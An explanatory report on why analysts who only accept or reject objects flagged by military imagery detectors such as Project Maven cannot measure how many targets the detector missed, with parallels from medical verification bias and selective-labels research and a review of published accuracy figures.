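# Missed objects when analysts review only what a detector flags in imagery

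## How analysts review objects flagged by a detector

Imagery analysts find and identify objects in pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use this work to locate vehicles, aircraft and ships, to choose targets and to warn of attacks. For most of the field's history, people searched the images by eye. Over the past decade, agencies have increasingly used detectors, which are computer-vision models that mark objects in an image and give each mark a confidence score. An analyst then looks at the marks and decides which show a real target.

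Reviewing flagged objects deals reasonably well with the detector's false alarms, because a person looks at each one. But in the simplest version of the workflow, nobody looks where the detector marked nothing, so the review doesn't catch objects the detector missed.

### One image, from collection to report

BAE Systems' *DeepObject Technical Brief* (2020), a defence contractor's account of its own detector, describes a search for small aircraft in a commercial satellite image of 876 square kilometres. At about half a metre per pixel, the image has 3,340 million pixels, far too many for a detector to process at once. Software therefore cuts such an image into tiles or slides a window across it. If the tiles were 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, for example, there would be about 3,340 of them, each covering roughly half a kilometre by half a kilometre.

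The detector works through the tiles and picks out candidates, which are patches of pixels that resemble the objects in its training pictures. It gives each candidate a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means the detector is right nine times in ten only if somebody has checked that on similar imagery. Some products work in several passes. BAE's first model discards regions that seem empty, along with any aircraft it missed in them, and a later model re-examines only the remaining candidates to reduce false alarms.

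The software then discards candidates that score below a confidence threshold. The rest are the flagged detections, which go to an analyst, usually as boxes on the image or points on a map. The analyst opens each one, zooms in, may compare it with an older image or one from another sensor, and accepts or rejects it. Accepted detections go into the report. In BAE's workflow, analysts "only have to verify" what the detector found.

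A vehicle can drop out of this process in two ways. The detector may score it too low, say 0.35 against a threshold of 0.5, or may never propose it as a candidate. In both cases the analyst sees a stretch of ground with no box on it. The people who run the system may be able to tell the cases apart if they keep the discarded scores, because only a vehicle that was proposed will have one. Lowering the threshold can recover only the low-scoring candidates, and it usually adds false alarms.

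### Counting the errors

Suppose the area contains 100 vehicles. The detector flags 80 of them and also flags 20 things that are not vehicles, such as sheds and shadows.

| | Vehicle there | No vehicle there |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 correct detections | 20 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 20 misses | the rest of the image |

A false alarm is a detection that is not a real target, and a miss is a real target that the detector did not flag. Precision is the share of detections that are real targets. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. If the imagery contains 100 real targets and the detector flags 100 objects, 80 of which are real targets, then precision and recall are both 80 percent and the miss rate is 20 percent.

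Precision and recall are equal here only because the number of marks happens to equal the number of vehicles. If the detector produced 60 false alarms instead of 20, precision would fall to 80 out of 140, or 57 percent, while recall would stay at 80 percent. The bottom right cell of the table has no number because empty ground has no natural units to count. Dividing the image into tiles solves this, since one can count the tiles that contain no vehicle.

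Prevalence is how common the target is in the imagery searched. If each of the 100 vehicles stood in its own tile of an image the size of BAE's, about 3 percent of the tiles would contain one. If the same detector searches an equally large area with a similar background but only 10 vehicles, it flags 8 of them and still raises about 20 false alarms. Recall stays at 80 percent, but precision drops to 8 out of 28, or 29 percent, and the analyst spends most of the shift rejecting false alarms. Precision measured over a crowded military base is therefore a poor guide to the same detector's precision over open desert.

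### Why the machine looks first

Analysts usually review only what a detector flags because there is too much imagery to review in full. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping pace would take about 31,000 analysts. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which builds and runs computer-vision models for imagery, has nearly 16,000 staff in total. The estimate is good for an order of magnitude at best, because it comes from an executive of a firm that sells the imagery and CSIS gives no method for it. Even if it were ten times too high, reviewing one company's imagery would occupy about 3,000 analysts full time.

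Drone video posed the same problem earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in 2017 that a team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of the sensor data from one drone. The supply of data is still growing, and NGA says on its public page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that geospatial data could triple over five to ten years.

Targets are also very small. In a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the NGA, compared the task with face recognition at an airport gate, where the face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view. The objects his agency must identify from space fill about 0.02 percent. Whitworth did not say which objects or images he had in mind, and in many searches the object fills even less of the image. On BAE's image, 0.02 percent is a patch more than 400 metres on a side, and a light aircraft covers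 less than a thousandth of that patch.

Human searchers also miss objects. BAE had three experienced analysts search its image for small aircraft without help from the detector. One found five in 10 hours and 40 minutes, another found four in 2 hours, and the third found four in 8 hours. The detector flagged nine in under an hour. BAE estimated that an analyst could have verified those nine in a few minutes, and this time saving is the commercial case for machine-first review.

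The same trial is much weaker evidence on misses. BAE credits its detector with 100 percent recall, but it scored everyone against a list of the nine aircraft that the detector had found. A tenth aircraft that neither the software nor the analysts noticed would not appear in the results. The trial also used only one image, which BAE chose. It does make it believable that tired people overlook small objects, which was also the Pentagon's starting point. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, as saying in a 2026 demonstration that people watching screens for 16 hours "get distracted, they miss things".

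### Three workflows behind the words "human review"

An official who says that analysts review the detector's output could mean any of three quite different jobs.

In accept-or-reject review, analysts judge each object the detector flags and do not search the rest of the imagery. The review ends when they have judged every flagged object, even if the detector missed others elsewhere in the imagery.

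An analyst can also view the whole image or video with the detector's marks drawn over it. Analysts worked this way when the US military first fielded Maven, its computer-vision programme. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) described an algorithm that put boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in video from small ScanEagle drones while analysts watched the feed and corrected its mistakes. An analyst working this way may notice a truck with no box around it. The likelihood depends on how much the boxes affect where the analyst looks, and on whether the job includes looking for unmarked objects.

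Having an analyst search all the same imagery without knowing what the detector flagged, as BAE's three analysts did, takes the most work. Someone then compares the two sets of results, and any real object that the analyst found but the detector did not flag is a documented miss. The count is a minimum, since the analyst will have overlooked some objects too.

The first two jobs are easy to confuse because the analyst can see the same imagery with boxes on it in both. They differ in the analyst's instructions and the time available. Anyone checking a claim of human review should therefore ask what area the analyst had to cover, whether the boxes were visible during the search, and how long it took. An analyst who cleared 876 square kilometres in ten minutes was doing accept-or-reject review, even if the written procedure describes something else.

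### What is public about Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, and fielded its first algorithms that December. Google, an early partner, faced employee protests in 2018 and did not renew its contract, which ended in 2019. According to Lawfare, early users fed Maven's detections into their existing drone-video software until a prototype from the data company Palantir grew into a dedicated platform, the Maven Smart System (MSS). In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took the geospatial work, including the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which paid for the MSS licences and managed its text functions. In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the MSS become a programme of record, with its own stable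 funding, by the end of September. The memo also moved oversight of the MSS from the NGA to the CDAO, within 30 days according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Standard.

The detector and the screen are separate, although news coverage often uses "Maven" for the platform. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group (2024) that the MSS is roughly the graphical interface and the NGA's Maven the engine behind it. The distinction matters more since the March order, which transfers the administration, oversight and support of the MSS. The passages that DefenseScoop quoted from the order do not mention the detection models. If the NGA goes on building those models, different organisations will hold the records of what the detector discarded and what users accepted.

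Of the three workflows, public descriptions of the MSS most clearly support accept-or-reject review. CSIS, which saw unpublished Palantir documents, lists "human validation of AI labeling" among the interface's functions and describes software that flags objects so that analysts can concentrate on them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system, reports that it "automatically highlights images for intelligence analysts to review". In a 2020 exercise, a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice, after which a message went to a rocket launcher, according to a Bloomberg feature reproduced in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The soldiers were also poring over the images themselves, so this was not pure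 accept-or-reject review.

The interface would also allow analysts to read whole images with the marks overlaid. CSIS describes potential targets appearing inside yellow boxes in live satellite or drone video, so a user can also see the ground around each box. CSIS does not say whether anyone is assigned to search that ground. In his demonstration, Stanley described a sequence of mouse clicks after which "it becomes a detection". It is unclear whether he was confirming a mark the software had already made or creating one by hand. If users can create their own marks, the MSS at least has a way to record objects that the detector missed.

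None of these accounts gives evidence that analysts search the full image without the detector's marks. The accounts also omit who sets the confidence threshold, whether users can call up candidates below it, and whether the system stores those candidates. The closest thing to an independent human record is the NGA's structured observations, in which analysts archive what they see in a searchable format. Whitworth described the practice to the Defense Writers Group but did not say whether anyone compares those entries with the detector's output.

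The lack of any mention of such checks is weak evidence that they do not exist. Probasco deliberately left out details of the MSS because it is an operational system. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions, citing operational security, and Palantir referred the questions it received to the Pentagon. People also see Maven's detections outside the MSS. *How AI Innovation Transformed the Battlefield* (2025), by ECS, a contractor on the programme, stresses that Maven's output goes to many other systems, and the NGA's public page says the same. Each of those systems may have its own review procedure, so an answer for the MSS would not necessarily apply to the rest of Maven.

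Outside Maven, analysts still search a good deal of American imagery themselves. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, complains that US agencies still rely mainly on manual scanning, and urges them to make machine-first detection the default and "manual scanning the exception". The case for speed is strong, but manual scanning also lets analysts find objects that no detector flagged, so an agency that took this advice would need another way to find them.

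## Why accepted and rejected detections cannot reveal missed objects

An agency that relies on accept-or-reject review soon builds up a log of thousands of human judgements about its detector. These judgements don't measure how often the detector misses objects, and adding more of them doesn't help.

### One log, three miss rates

Take a detector that flags 1,000 objects, of which analysts accept 800 and reject 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the analysts are always right. (They aren't, and a later section deals with their errors.)

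| | Real target | No real target |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 accepted | 200 rejected |
| Not flagged | unknown number of misses | unknown |

Precision depends only on the flagged row and is 800 out of 1,000, or 80 percent. Recall is 800 ÷ (800 + misses), but nobody examined the row that contains the misses, so the same log is consistent with very different recall values.

| Misses | Real targets in the imagery | Precision | Recall |
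|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 80% | 100% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 3,200 | 4,000 | 80% | 20% |

In all three cases, the analysts would see the same 1,000 boxes and make the same decisions. If a second team rechecked every box, the agency would have a better estimate of precision but not of recall.

The size of the search area limits the number of misses only loosely. If software cuts the imagery into 50,000 tiles, with at most one vehicle in each, then 49,000 tiles have no flag. The detector could have missed anywhere from 0 to 49,000 vehicles, so recall lies between 1.6 and 100 percent.

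Calculating recall carelessly can hide the missed objects. Every real target in the log is there because the detector flagged it, so the detector is credited with finding 800 out of 800 confirmed targets. Any detector, however bad, would score 100 percent this way. BAE's 100 percent recall had this flaw. Whether finding all the confirmed targets is evidence of a good detector depends on how people came to look at those targets.

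### The same gap in medical testing

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Doctors send patients who screen positive for a definitive check such as a biopsy, but most who screen negative don't get one. If researchers then calculate sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from the checked patients alone, the result is too high, because those patients include few of the sick people whom the test missed. This is called partial verification bias, and it is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26 percent had the bias without their authors recognising it.

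*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a case very close to imagery review. Before operating on cancer of the oesophagus, doctors may use a PET scan to look for tumours elsewhere in the body. They can biopsy each hotspot on the scan, but where there is no hotspot, they can't know where to put the needle. De Groot and colleagues explain that when the test result alone decides who gets the definitive check, estimates of predictive values remain unbiased but estimates of sensitivity do not. The same is true in imagery review, where positive predictive value is called precision and sensitivity is called recall. Unlike the doctors, though, an imagery analyst can check places the detector didn't flag, by opening the stored tiles, at no risk to anyone.

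In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that is still in wide use. It takes the rate of disease among the checked negatives and applies it to all the negatives. In the terms used for detectors, the formula is:

recall = (F × p) ÷ (F × p + U × e)

F is the number of flagged tiles, and p is the share of them that contain a real target. U is the number of unflagged tiles, and the elusion rate, e, is the share of them that contain a real target. Checkers estimate p and e from the tiles they examine.

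Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91 percent. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result, which gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. Sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

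Suppose that none of the 400 had a biopsy. The rate of cancer among checked negatives would be zero divided by zero, so the formula would have no answer. An agency that only accepts or rejects detections has the same problem. Entering zero for e would give a recall of 100 percent, but only by assuming that the detector missed nothing.

Cronin and Vickers note that the correction needs at least one checked negative, but they mainly argue that a handful is still too few. With one cancer among the 40 checked negatives instead of five, the corrected sensitivity rises from 57 to 87 percent, and with none it reaches 100. They found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100 percent after correction because the researchers had found no cancers among the negatives they checked. Finding one would have lowered the figure to 70 percent. They doubt that any statistical method can solve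 this problem when the checked negatives include no cancers, and a log with no checked negatives provides even less information.

The formula also assumes that the checked negatives resemble the unchecked ones. If analysts open unflagged tiles only where a radio intercept suggests vehicles are present, they will find more vehicles per tile than average, and the correction will overestimate the number of missed vehicles. De Groot and colleagues point out that the available data can't test this assumption. That is the reason for choosing unflagged tiles at random, which a later section explains.

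### The same gap in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers encountered this difficulty when comparing software with judges. A court might want to know whether software can predict which defendants will fail to appear for their hearing. It has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analyses how earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, so that those cases are not a random sample. This is still a problem in evaluating AI. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes its core as having to evaluate with data collected under the decision system one hopes to improve.

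In accept-or-reject review, a detector's flag determines whether a person checks a result, much as a judge's release order determines whether a defendant's outcome becomes known. Detectors are a harder case than bail because the software under test also determines which of its own results a person will check. In bail, judges make that selection.

Unrepresentative samples are often corrected by weighting. If a certain kind of case had a one in ten chance of being checked, each checked case counts ten times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why this often fails. Weighting requires every case to have some chance of being checked, and some cases have none. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. In pure accept-or-reject review, all unflagged imagery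 has zero chance of being checked, so its weight would be one divided by zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also needs to assume, among other things, that every kind of case has a real chance of a known outcome before it can give a single value. Where decision-makers also act on information missing from the data, it gives only a range of possible values, comparable to the range of 1.6 to 100 percent above.

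To work around this gap, De-Arteaga and colleagues treat experts' predictions as true where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable for the child-maltreatment hotline they studied, where experienced staff screen out some calls with near certainty. It doesn't work for imagery when no expert has looked at the unflagged areas. Treating the absence of a flag as an expert's judgment that nothing is there would again assume that the detector has a recall of 100 percent.

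The gap can also persist through retraining. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that a model that never receives true labels for some group of cases can only extrapolate to them. If an agency retrains its detector only on accepted and rejected detections, the training set will include many corrected false alarms but no missed objects. Precision could then rise with every version while the detector kept missing the same kinds of vehicle.

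### Confidence scores

Some systems may keep the candidates that scored below the confidence threshold, and these seem to allow an estimate of recall without further human work. Suppose the detector discarded 1,000 candidates with an average score of 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20 percent of candidates scored 0.2 are real, then about 200 of the discarded candidates are real targets. With the 800 accepted detections, estimated recall is 800 / (800 + 200), or 80 percent.

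The calculation depends on calibration below the threshold, on the imagery in question. An agency can use its log to check calibration above the threshold, by seeing whether analysts accept about nine in ten of the detections scored 0.9. Below the threshold it has no decisions to compare. Calibration on the developer's test images is a poor substitute. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors applied to new kinds of images, reports that calibration often breaks in the move. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can vary with the class and size of the object. Repairing it without labels from the new images is difficult. (The US Air Force has had its own trouble with an overconfident model; the next section has the details.)

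Better statistics can't remove the need for labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduces a method that predicts a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence scores. The method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. The paper also proves that any such method relies on assumptions about how the new data differ from the old. An agency could sensibly use a method like this as an alarm, but if it used one to measure recall, the result would be only as good as an assumption that somebody has to check against labelled imagery.

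A change in imagery may also cause errors that reviewers mostly cannot see. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a detector on one set of driving images, tuned its thresholds on similar images, and tested it on another set. Its errors on that last set were mostly missed objects, which accept-or-reject review would not have caught.

Some missed objects have no score. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced where misses arise inside two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 29 percent of objects and RetinaNet missed 33 percent. In about 20 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 6 percent of RetinaNet's, no candidate region covered the object. For most of the other missed objects, the detector had a candidate region but mistook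 it for background and gave every target class a score below 0.3. A system that stored only its final output would keep no record of these objects either.

*ContextShift* (2026) tested detectors on objects in altered surroundings. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the misses, but most of the loss came from objects for which the detectors made no matching prediction. The objects that the detectors still found kept almost the same high scores as before, so a manager who watched only the scores of flagged detections would have seen little sign of trouble. *ContextShift* and Miller and colleagues did not study satellite imagery, so their percentages may not transfer to it. Their results still show that adding up discarded scores can leave out a large part of the misses.

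A model could instead directly estimate the probability that a patch of ground is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used street scenes to compare standard models with one designed for this. Even after the usual rescaling of their scores, the standard models were at least ten times worse calibrated about empty regions. The test plan for a reconnaissance robot, *Zephyron* (2026), includes a calibration check on the objects the detector reports and correctly states that this check "cannot account for unreported objects and cannot replace recall".

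### Few rejections and no complaints

A low rejection rate does not show that the detector missed few objects, though a programme office may cite it as evidence. The rejection rate is one minus precision, and in the example above it is 20 percent whether the detector missed nothing or 3,200 vehicles. An operator can lower the rate by raising the confidence threshold, but the detector will then usually miss more objects.

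Choosing the detector with the lowest rejection rate can mean choosing one that misses more objects. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors, which search for whatever a user describes in words, on aerial images with 86,558 labelled objects. LLMDet found 7 percent of the objects, and 44 percent of its flags were correct. OWLv2 found 25 percent of the objects, and its published scores imply that about 31 percent of its flags were correct. Analysts would therefore have rejected a smaller share of LLMDet's flags, even though it missed more objects. These models had no special training on aerial images, so a purpose-built military detector should do much better than either.

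User satisfaction is no better as evidence of what a search missed. In the classic demonstration, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied two lawyers who used a document search system to defend a large corporate lawsuit with about 40,000 documents on file. Paralegals turned the lawyers' written requests into searches and revised them as often as the lawyers wished. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

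Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the file where they expected to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. They mixed these into the lawyers' review without identifying them as samples. Across 40 requests, average precision was 79 percent and average recall was 20 percent, which almost exactly matches the worst row of the table above. The recall figure is an upper bound because they sampled only parts of the file. In one request, every retrieved document was relevant, but the search had found less than 3 percent of the relevant documents. In another, precision was 99 percent and recall was 79 percent. Nearly every retrieved document was relevant in both searches, so the lawyers could hardly have told from the results which search had missed more.

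The lawyers were careful reviewers. When they unknowingly judged the same documents again, their answers were almost perfectly consistent. They could recognise an important document, but they had no way to notice the ones the search never returned. An analyst who reviews only flagged detections is in much the same position. Searching text for words is a different technical problem from finding vehicles in pixels, though, so the 20 percent figure cannot be used to estimate a modern detector's recall.

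Complaints are still worth recording. If a patrol meets a tank in an area the detector had searched, and someone confirms that the tank was visible in the image, the complaint documents a miss. But complaints depend on a patrol happening to pass, so they can establish a minimum number of misses but not the miss rate.

### What the log can still show

The log is good evidence on precision, and it can show where precision is poor, for example over one type of terrain. It also gives a minimum number of targets. The number of accepted detections is much harder to interpret as a sign of recall, because it also depends on how many targets are present. Cancer screening programmes have the same problem when they compare clinics. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* illustrates that a clinic with lower sensitivity can find more disease than a better clinic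 if its patients are at higher risk. Similarly, a detector with 60 percent recall would find 600 vehicles in a garrison of 1,000, while one with 90 percent recall would find 450 at a site with only 500.

If the log includes scores, an agency can work out how many accepted detections it would have lost at a higher threshold. Suppose 120 of the 800 accepted detections scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would have left 680, so recall would have been 85 percent of whatever it was before. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses a related idea called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. Researchers know the outcomes for more of a lenient judge's defendants, and can use those outcomes to test stricter rules. But decisions made at a threshold of 0.5 can't show what a threshold of 0.3 would have found.

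An agency can compare the recall of two detectors by running both over the same imagery and having analysts review every flag. Suppose analysts accept 800 detections from detector A and 600 from detector B. If the imagery contains T real targets, A's recall is 800 ÷ T and B's is 600 ÷ T. Dividing one by the other cancels T, so A's recall is 1.33 times B's. But T is still unknown, so the two recalls could be 80 and 60 percent, or 20 and 15 percent.

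Medical researchers use this result to compare screening tests when they can't check the negatives. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* describes the version that matches the two-detector case, where everyone takes both tests and anyone positive on either gets the definitive check. *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests* (2016) confirms that the ratio holds even when the number of misses is unknown. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) points out that if each test goes to a different group of people, the disease must be equally common in both groups. An agency that ran detector A over military bases and detector B over desert therefore couldn't compare their recall from the two counts. Analysts must also apply the same standard to both detectors, which is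 easier if they don't know which one produced a flag. Under those conditions, the ratio is enough to decide whether a new version finds more objects than the old one.

Comparing two detectors also reveals some of the targets each one missed. Suppose analysts accept 900 different targets from detectors A and B, of which both found 500, only A found 300 and only B found 100. A therefore missed at least 100, and its recall is at most 800 out of 900, or 89 percent. This rules out the first row of the table, where A missed nothing, but A could still have missed 3,200.

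Evaluators sometimes report that 89 percent as if it were true recall. It is pooled recall, which treats the combined finds of several systems as the full list of targets. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, used pooled recall for software that links names in a text to Wikipedia entries. They let reviewers accept, correct or remove a link, but deliberately gave them no way to add a name that the software had missed. They then scored recall against all the links that reviewers had accepted, from two models and the existing human labels. They acknowledge that this design may limit coverage. A name absent from all three sources would not count against any of them.

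Detectors are likely to share such misses. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (Anirudh and Turaga, 2014) notes that missed objects tend to look very much like the background to the software, which is why the detector missed them. Both A and B may well miss a vehicle under camouflage netting, particularly if their developers trained them on similar pictures. If the area holds 3,100 such vehicles besides the 900 that the two detectors found, A's recall is 20 percent, but its pooled recall is still 89 percent.

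The overlap between the detectors gives a fair estimate of A's recall if the targets B found are a representative sample of all the targets. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals by catching them twice. A found 500 of the 600 targets that B found, which puts A's estimated recall at 83 percent. If both detectors find the vehicles in the open and miss the ones under netting, this estimate is too high because it is based only on the easier targets.

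## Published figures on US military and intelligence computer vision

Since 2017, officials and reporters have made public only a handful of percentages for American military detectors. Most describe how often the software was "correct" or "accurate". None comes with the number of targets in the test, the confidence threshold or a definition of "correct" or "accurate". The figures give a fair idea of how badly a detector can perform in unfamiliar surroundings, but little idea of how many objects it misses in routine use.

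### What "accuracy" can mean

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions that nothing is there. It is nearly useless for judging a search over mostly empty ground. Suppose software cuts an image into 3,340 tiles and 100 of them contain a vehicle. A detector that never flags anything has zero recall but 97 percent accuracy, because it is right about the other 3,240 tiles.

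When officials say that a detector was right 80 percent of the time, they could mean precision, recall or correct labelling, which is the share of the objects it found that it named correctly, such as calling a truck a truck and not a tank. Suppose an area has 100 vehicles and a detector flags 50 places. If 40 of those places contain vehicles, its precision is 80 percent. If it names the type correctly for 32 of those 40, its correct labelling is also 80 percent. But its recall is 40 percent, because it found only 40 of the 100 vehicles. An official could truthfully say that this system was right 80 percent of the time without disclosing that it missed 60 vehicles.

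The wording of a published figure sometimes suggests whether it measures recall (a percentage of tanks) or precision (a percentage of detections). But most of these figures come from interviews and briefings, where people don't choose their denominators carefully, so any reading of them is partly a guess.

### The ScanEagle trial of 2017

The oldest figures come from a December 2017 Defense One article. Maven's first algorithms were then helping analysts with video from a ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80 percent of the time just over a week in.

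The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to the longer text that UAS Vision reprinted. It had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the deployment site looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, cited more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals absent from some of the training video.

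The 60 and 80 percent figures most likely refer to correct labelling, because the article lists types of object and the only error it describes is the software mischaracterising one, which the analyst then corrects. If so, a car with no box around it would not count as an error. The article doesn't say how many objects the team scored or whether both figures come from the same video. If the team scored each version of the software on that day's flights, easier footage could explain part of the gain. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* later restated the result as an "accuracy rate of about 80 percent", which sounds more like a controlled measurement than the original article's wording.

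*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that gives a less flattering account of the same period. According to the review, special operators in Somalia received Maven's algorithms at the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, they later found that the models could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles, but more than half of the detections were wrong. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, was therefore below 50 percent. This wouldn't contradict the 80 percent figure even if both came from the same place, because a detector can identify most real objects correctly and still mistake many bushes for objects.

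Kraus also retells an early success from the book, in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes during a live raid after every human screener had overlooked the person. Stories like this are evidence that detectors catch things people miss. Cases in which both the software and the screeners miss someone reach the public far less easily, because nobody saw anything to report.

The Maven team and its contractors have retrained and replaced these algorithms many times since then, so neither 60 nor 80 percent is a sensible estimate for a detector in service today.

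### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at first, on slanting views from a sensor used to search for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On this data it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

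Simpson was comparing the program's answers with its confidence in those answers, so the 25 percent probably measures precision or correct labelling. A missile for which the program gave no answer would not affect either number. Defense One's report doesn't give the number of missiles or how many the program missed.

The result is more useful as a warning about confidence scores. Raising the threshold helps little when wrong answers also score around 0.9, and summing those scores would not give a meaningful estimate of missed objects.

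Analysts who only accepted or rejected the program's marks would have noticed this failure within minutes, because three out of four marks would have been wrong. If the steeper angle had instead caused the program to overlook the missiles, the same analysts would have had unusually few marks to review and might not have noticed the failure.

Simpson blamed the training data, as did Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator who calls software like this brittle. Cummings says a program becomes brittle when its training data contain too much of one kind of image and too little of others, and that armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the poor result. The system was not in field use, so the 25 percent figure doesn't describe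 software that analysts were relying on.

### Maven and the analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg. In the podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), the host says people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven does so closer to 60 percent of the time. Experts told Manson that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30 percent when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when Maven was searching for a new type of object.

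Maven's 60 percent figure sounds more like recall than any other public figure, since the natural reading is that Maven identified 60 of every 100 tanks. It might instead come from a test in which people and software looked at cropped pictures and picked out those containing a tank, which is much easier than finding a tank in a whole satellite image. The podcast doesn't say how long the analysts had, whether they and Maven worked on the same images, or how many false alarms either produced. The number of false alarms matters because a detector that called every vehicle a tank would correctly identify 100 percent of the tanks. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's reporting, broadens the claim by saying that Maven identified "objects" about 60 percent of the time, while the podcast mentions only a tank.

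If both figures are recall on the same images, analysts who search by eye find 84 of every 100 tanks. In accept-or-reject review, analysts see only the tanks Maven flags, so they can find at most 60, even if they recognise every one. If they recognised 84 percent of the flagged tanks, they would find about 50, although they would probably do better because the tanks Maven flags are likely to be the easier ones.

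This doesn't mean that the Army should go back to searching by eye, since the main argument for Maven is that it can find more tanks in the same time. If it covers ten times as much imagery as the analysts, with tanks equally common throughout, it flags 600 tanks while the analysts find 84. But it also misses 400 tanks, and the Army may regard the imagery containing them as searched. When analysts search by eye, everyone knows that the imagery they didn't reach still hasn't been searched.

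Figures like the 84 percent are rare. Manson told The Wire China in an interview about the book that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that comparing them with people was unfair, because algorithms could cover far more territory than any person and then bring up objects for a person to check. That is a good argument about volume, but it has no bearing on how many tanks the algorithms missed on the ground they covered.

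### Falls between regions

The lowest published figures are for detectors used in a new region. Manson told The Wire China that once the algorithms were good enough in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Their performance fell to "30 percent accuracy or lower". In Ukraine, the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

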